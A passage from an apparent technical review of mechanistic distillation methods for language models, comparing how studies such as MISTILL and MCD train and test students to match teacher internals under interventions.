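CKA is the cosine similarity between the tables. It equals 1 when the heads' activations are identical up to rotation and scale. The full loss is the ordinary loss on the teacher's answers plus $0.5(1-\mathrm{CKA})$ for each pair. Training updates only the circuit heads, which make up 11% to 15% of the student's heads.

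The table compares accuracy with several controls. The teacher scored 0.85 on entity tracking and 0.76 on beliefs.

| Training | Entities, 1B | Entities, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Answers and CKA, randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
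| Answers and CKA, whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Answers and CKA, matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Random pairing is a weak control because it left the students worse than they were before training. The whole-layer control, which is more demanding, applies the same loss to the attention output of whole layers at the same relative depth and updates the same student weights. Matched heads beat it by 2 to 5 points, and the difference was statistically significant in every case except the larger student on beliefs. The choice of pairs therefore affects accuracy, and DIITO lacks this kind of evidence.

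Wadhwa and colleagues also tested the 1-billion-parameter student's internals on new entity-tracking prompts. The average CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71, compared with 0.41 after training on answers alone, so the effect of the training loss generalised to these prompts. In the three pairs most involved in fetching the answer, the share of attention that the student's heads put on the correct object rose from 37% to 56%, compared with 44% after training on answers alone.

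The most direct test used path patching, which replaces one head's contribution with its value from a corrupted prompt and measures the change in the right answer's probability. This gives every head an importance score. Across the 34 pairs, the rank correlation between the student's scores and the teacher's was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone and 0.55 after circuit distillation.

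The rise to 0.55 is evidence that the student's heads came to divide the computation more as the teacher's do, but the estimate is imprecise. With 34 pairs, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.75, which includes the 0.27 from ordinary training. The test also covers only one student and one task. Another measure moved the other way, since the student's 20 most important heads at the end of the prompt all belonged to the selected circuit before training, but only 18 did after circuit distillation.

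The correlation also compares importance rankings, not responses to matched swaps. Suppose the most important teacher head carries the object's name, while the student head paired with it carries the object's position in the list. Both heads would rank first, and corrupting either would ruin the answer. But a swap from a prompt that lists the same objects in a different order would affect the two models differently. Wadhwa and colleagues did not run such swaps.

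### Activations that the student can use

Training a student to match its teacher's activations can also fail because the student's later layers cannot use those activations. Shi and colleagues found this when they inserted a teacher's activations into a student, and they designed a training method based on this finding. They first train small maps that add information from the teacher's activations to a frozen copy of the student, so that the copy's predictions resemble the teacher's. They then train the student to reproduce the copy's activations on text the student writes. The trained student runs without the teacher or the maps.

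Across three teacher-student pairs, students trained this way scored 39% to 41% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 33% to 39% for on-policy distillation from outputs. In one pair, Shi and colleagues copied some of the trained student's layers into the untrained student. Copying layers 1 to 7 raised its accuracy from 15% to 32%, and copying layers 8 to 14 instead raised it to 34%. The fully trained student reached 41%.

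That intervention locates what the student learned, but it compares the student only with an earlier version of itself. The training target also differs from the teacher's mechanism by design, because it consists of activations that work in the student's existing layers. A student could match this target using a computation that the teacher never performs.

### Supervising where the student looks

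The hospital-coding study, *Characterize Then Distill*, is a useful contrast because it tested its students with an intervention unlike anything in their training. Its method, MISTILL, trains a student on the teacher's written reasoning and on where the teacher attends when it chooses a diagnosis code. The model writes a code one character at a time, so each choice happens at a known token.

At these tokens, MISTILL compares the attention of the teacher's 40 most important heads with that of the student's 40 most important heads. The two models may split text into different tokens, so it adds up attention over stretches of text that both share: a line in the list of codes, a 32-word window of the patient's notes, or a sentence of the reasoning. The extra loss at one token is

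$$\mathrm{KL}(a_T \,\|\, a_S) + (m_S c_S - m_T c_T)^2$$

Here $a$ is the distribution of attention over these stretches, $m$ is the share of attention on the text relevant to the choice, and $c$ is the heads' direct contribution to the choice. The first term trains the student to distribute its attention as the teacher does, and the second links that attention to the answer. Training involves no swaps.

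The study evaluated the trained students with the copying test described earlier, which measures how much of the choice between similar codes a student's 40 most important heads restore. For SmolLM3-3B, the study also varied one part of the training at a time.

| Training of SmolLM3-3B | Share of the choice restored |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| Ordinary distillation | 0.48 |
| MISTILL | 0.77 |
| MISTILL at random positions | 0.30 |
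| MISTILL with unselected teacher heads | 0.41–0.46 |
| MISTILL on 40 random student heads | 0.59 |
| MISTILL on the 40 student heads that most oppose the choice | 0.84 |

The gain depends on supervising the right positions and on taking the target from the right teacher heads. Surprisingly, supervising student heads that had worked against the choice was at least as effective as supervising those that had supported it. In every version, 27 to 38 of the student's 40 most important heads after training were already in its top 40 before training. MISTILL therefore seems to strengthen parts that the student already had. The study does not claim that the method copies the teacher's algorithm.

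The gain is also specific to one kind of choice. In the other student, Qwen3-4B, MISTILL raised the restored share for similar codes from 0.84 to 0.87 but lowered it slightly for other characters of a code. MISTILL showed no advantage over ordinary distillation in two further settings, a question-answering dataset and a programming pilot.

### Changing the evidence

To test whether the Qwen3-4B students had learned to use the patient's notes as the teacher does, the study's author took notes that each supported one code, A, and rewrote the evidence to support a different code, B. Coding rules say that A and B should not appear together. A model that relies on the evidence should switch from A to B.

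An answer scored 1 if it contained A and not B, −1 if it contained B and not A, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar v$ for the average score over four answers, sensitivity to the evidence is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar v_{\text{original}} - \bar v_{\text{flipped}}\big)$$

A model that always switches from A to B has a $D$ of 1, and one that ignores the edit has a $D$ of 0. A model that drops A but never adopts B has a $D$ of 0.5.

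| Model | Sensitivity $D$ |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.511 |
| Three MISTILL students | 0.178, 0.223, 0.242 |
| Three students from ordinary distillation | 0.174, 0.205, 0.208 |

The two kinds of student differed by 0.019 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.061. This interval excludes an improvement of 0.10, the smallest that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Students trained at higher numerical precision reached 0.258 to 0.288, again with no detectable difference between the methods. The teacher gave code B without A in 45% of its answers to the edited notes, while the MISTILL students in the table did so in only 8% to 10%. Most of their sensitivity came from dropping A rather than adopting B.

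This is strong evidence against a large benefit for these students, but the test used only the Qwen3-4B students, whose internal results MISTILL had barely changed. It did not include SmolLM3-3B, where the change was large. The sample was also small. The author reviewed 80 proposed cases and kept 33, rejecting most of the others because no coherent rewrite was possible. Every case began with a note that the teacher had coded correctly, which favours the teacher, so part of its lead may reflect better performance on the original notes.

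$D$ also measures only whether a model follows the evidence. Measuring interventional fidelity would require comparing the students' answers with the teacher's case by case.

The study also found that a student can attend more strongly to evidence without relying on it much more. On two collections where professional coders had marked the relevant passages, the MISTILL student's heads attended more strongly to those passages than the ordinary student's did in over 95% of documents. Yet deleting the passages weakened the MISTILL student's choice by at most 1.4 percentage points more than it weakened the ordinary student's. Another experiment blocked selected heads from attending to the evidence while a model generated its answer. This had no detectable specific effect even on the teacher, perhaps because the model had already moved information from the evidence to other positions while processing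 the prompt.

### Training on edited inputs

Some methods intervene only on the input. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCD*, worked with models that answer a question about an image after seeing a few worked examples. Their method first finds the quarter of the content tokens that most support the teacher's answer, and replaces them with tokens of the same type from another prompt. Let $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_S$ be the resulting changes in the teacher's and student's output probabilities. The student learns to minimise

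$$\tfrac{1}{4}\lVert \Delta_T - \Delta_S \rVert_1$$

Suppose there are two possible answers and both models give the right one a probability of 0.9. Removing the evidence lowers it to 0.3 in the teacher and 0.8 in the student. The ordinary distillation loss on the original prompt is zero, but the intervention loss is 0.25. The intervention loss covers the removal of whole pieces of evidence, whereas Jacobian matching covers only tiny changes to the input. A second term trains the student to give the teacher's answer when only the evidence remains.

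Li and colleagues compared how much the same removals affected the teacher and the students on held-out prompts. The correlation was 0.39 before training, 0.45 after ordinary distillation and 0.68 after MCD. The average error in the size and direction of the response was 0.10 after ordinary distillation and 0.07 after MCD. Among the studies discussed here, this is the clearest sign that training under intervention can make a student respond more like its teacher on new inputs.

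The students also became more accurate, by an average of 4.68 points over ordinary distillation on seven benchmarks. A control suggests that some of this gain has little to do with finding the right evidence. On four of the benchmarks, ordinary distillation averaged 60.91, MCD with randomly chosen tokens 62.26, and full MCD 66.34, so about a quarter of the gain on these four remained with random tokens. The same could be true of DIITO's gains.

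The success in the held-out test applies only to the kind of edit used in training. The method also selected tokens whose removal affected the teacher, so a student that depends on other tokens might match the teacher on these removals and still respond differently from it when those other tokens change.

In *Learning to Focus*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used edits that should leave the answer unchanged. They looked for words in mathematics and programming problems that influenced the student's answer much more than the teacher's, and whose removal let both models answer correctly. They then trained the student to match the teacher on both the original and the shortened problems. A 3-billion-parameter student trained this way averaged 53.2% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.3% for ordinary distillation. Removing random words instead gave lower accuracy than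 ordinary distillation on two of the three benchmarks. They show that the method reduced distraction, but accuracy alone does not show whether the student responds to edits as its teacher does.

### Another meaning of "causal intervention"

Papers on distillation use "causal intervention" in more than one sense. In some, it means a statistical adjustment for confounders, which are variables that influence both a supposed cause and its effect. Guo and colleagues use this vocabulary, calling the distracting words "confounding tokens", but in practice they delete words from prompts.

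Take the student that gives "cow" a probability of 0.97 on grass and 0.30 on a beach. If 90% of cow photographs show grass and 10% a beach, its average is 0.90. Suppose that among all photographs, only 40% show grass and 60% a beach. Adjusting for the background uses these proportions instead:

$$0.4 \times 0.97 + 0.6 \times 0.30 \approx 0.57$$

In general, the adjustment replaces $P(a \mid x)$, how often background $a$ occurs with animal $x$, by $P(a)$, how often it occurs overall:

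$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_a P(y \mid x, a)\,P(a)$$

This can be a good way to stop a student from learning a misleading correlation, although the calculation is correct only if the list of confounders is complete. The calculation only reweights existing predictions, without editing a photograph, changing an activation or comparing the student with its teacher. A paper that reports a "causal" distillation method may therefore contain no intervention test. A reader can tell by checking what the experimenters changed, whether they changed it in both models, and which responses they compared.

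### Held-out inputs, interventions and sites

A student trained on swaps should do well on those swaps, so testing whether it has learned something more general requires interventions that were not part of training. The studies above differ in how far their tests go beyond the training interventions.

| Study | What the student learned to match | Later comparison with the teacher | What was new in that comparison |
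|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Answers after swaps | None under intervention | – |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Activations of paired heads | Importance of the same heads | Prompts and type of measurement |
| *Characterize Then Distill* | Attention at decision tokens | Sensitivity to rewritten evidence | Patients and type of intervention |
| Li and colleagues | Changes after removing evidence | Changes after removing evidence | Prompts |

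The base and source texts in the test should both be absent from training, and some should differ in kind from the training texts. If only the pairs are held out, the student may have learned what to do with the activations of each familiar text. A thousand texts make a million ordered pairs of base and source, so almost any random pair will be new even though the student has seen both texts many times. A student trained on swaps between sentences about when wars began could be tested on swaps from sentences about when wars ended, which distinguish a stored year from a stored answer.

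The choice of swap sites matters because swaps can create states that no ordinary input produces. Suppose a student stores the year in two places. On ordinary prompts the copies agree, and the student uses the first. During training, the experimenter always swaps the second copy, so the student learns to use the second whenever the copies disagree. It then passes every test at the trained site, but it still answers ordinary prompts from the first copy. Swapping only the first copy would not change the student's answer, because the copies would disagree and the student would use the second. If the teacher stores the year only at the site corresponding to the first copy, the same swap would change the teacher's answer and reveal the difference.

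An experimenter could train with swaps at some layers and test at others, or vary the share of tokens swapped. DIITO always swapped 30% of tokens, so tests at 10% and 60% would show whether the student had adapted specifically to that amount of disruption. The best new layers to test are those the student copied from its teacher, because a failure there is less likely to come from pairing the wrong student and teacher layers.

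Control students are as important as held-out tests. One control should train on the same texts for the same number of steps without swaps, and another should train with swaps under a wrong alignment. The second may well learn to pass at its own wrongly paired sites, because training can make an arbitrary alignment work. The students should therefore be compared at held-out sites and on new kinds of input. If the correctly aligned student matches the teacher better there than the controls do, at similar output fidelity, the improvement is hard to attribute to extra training examples or to practice with swaps in general.
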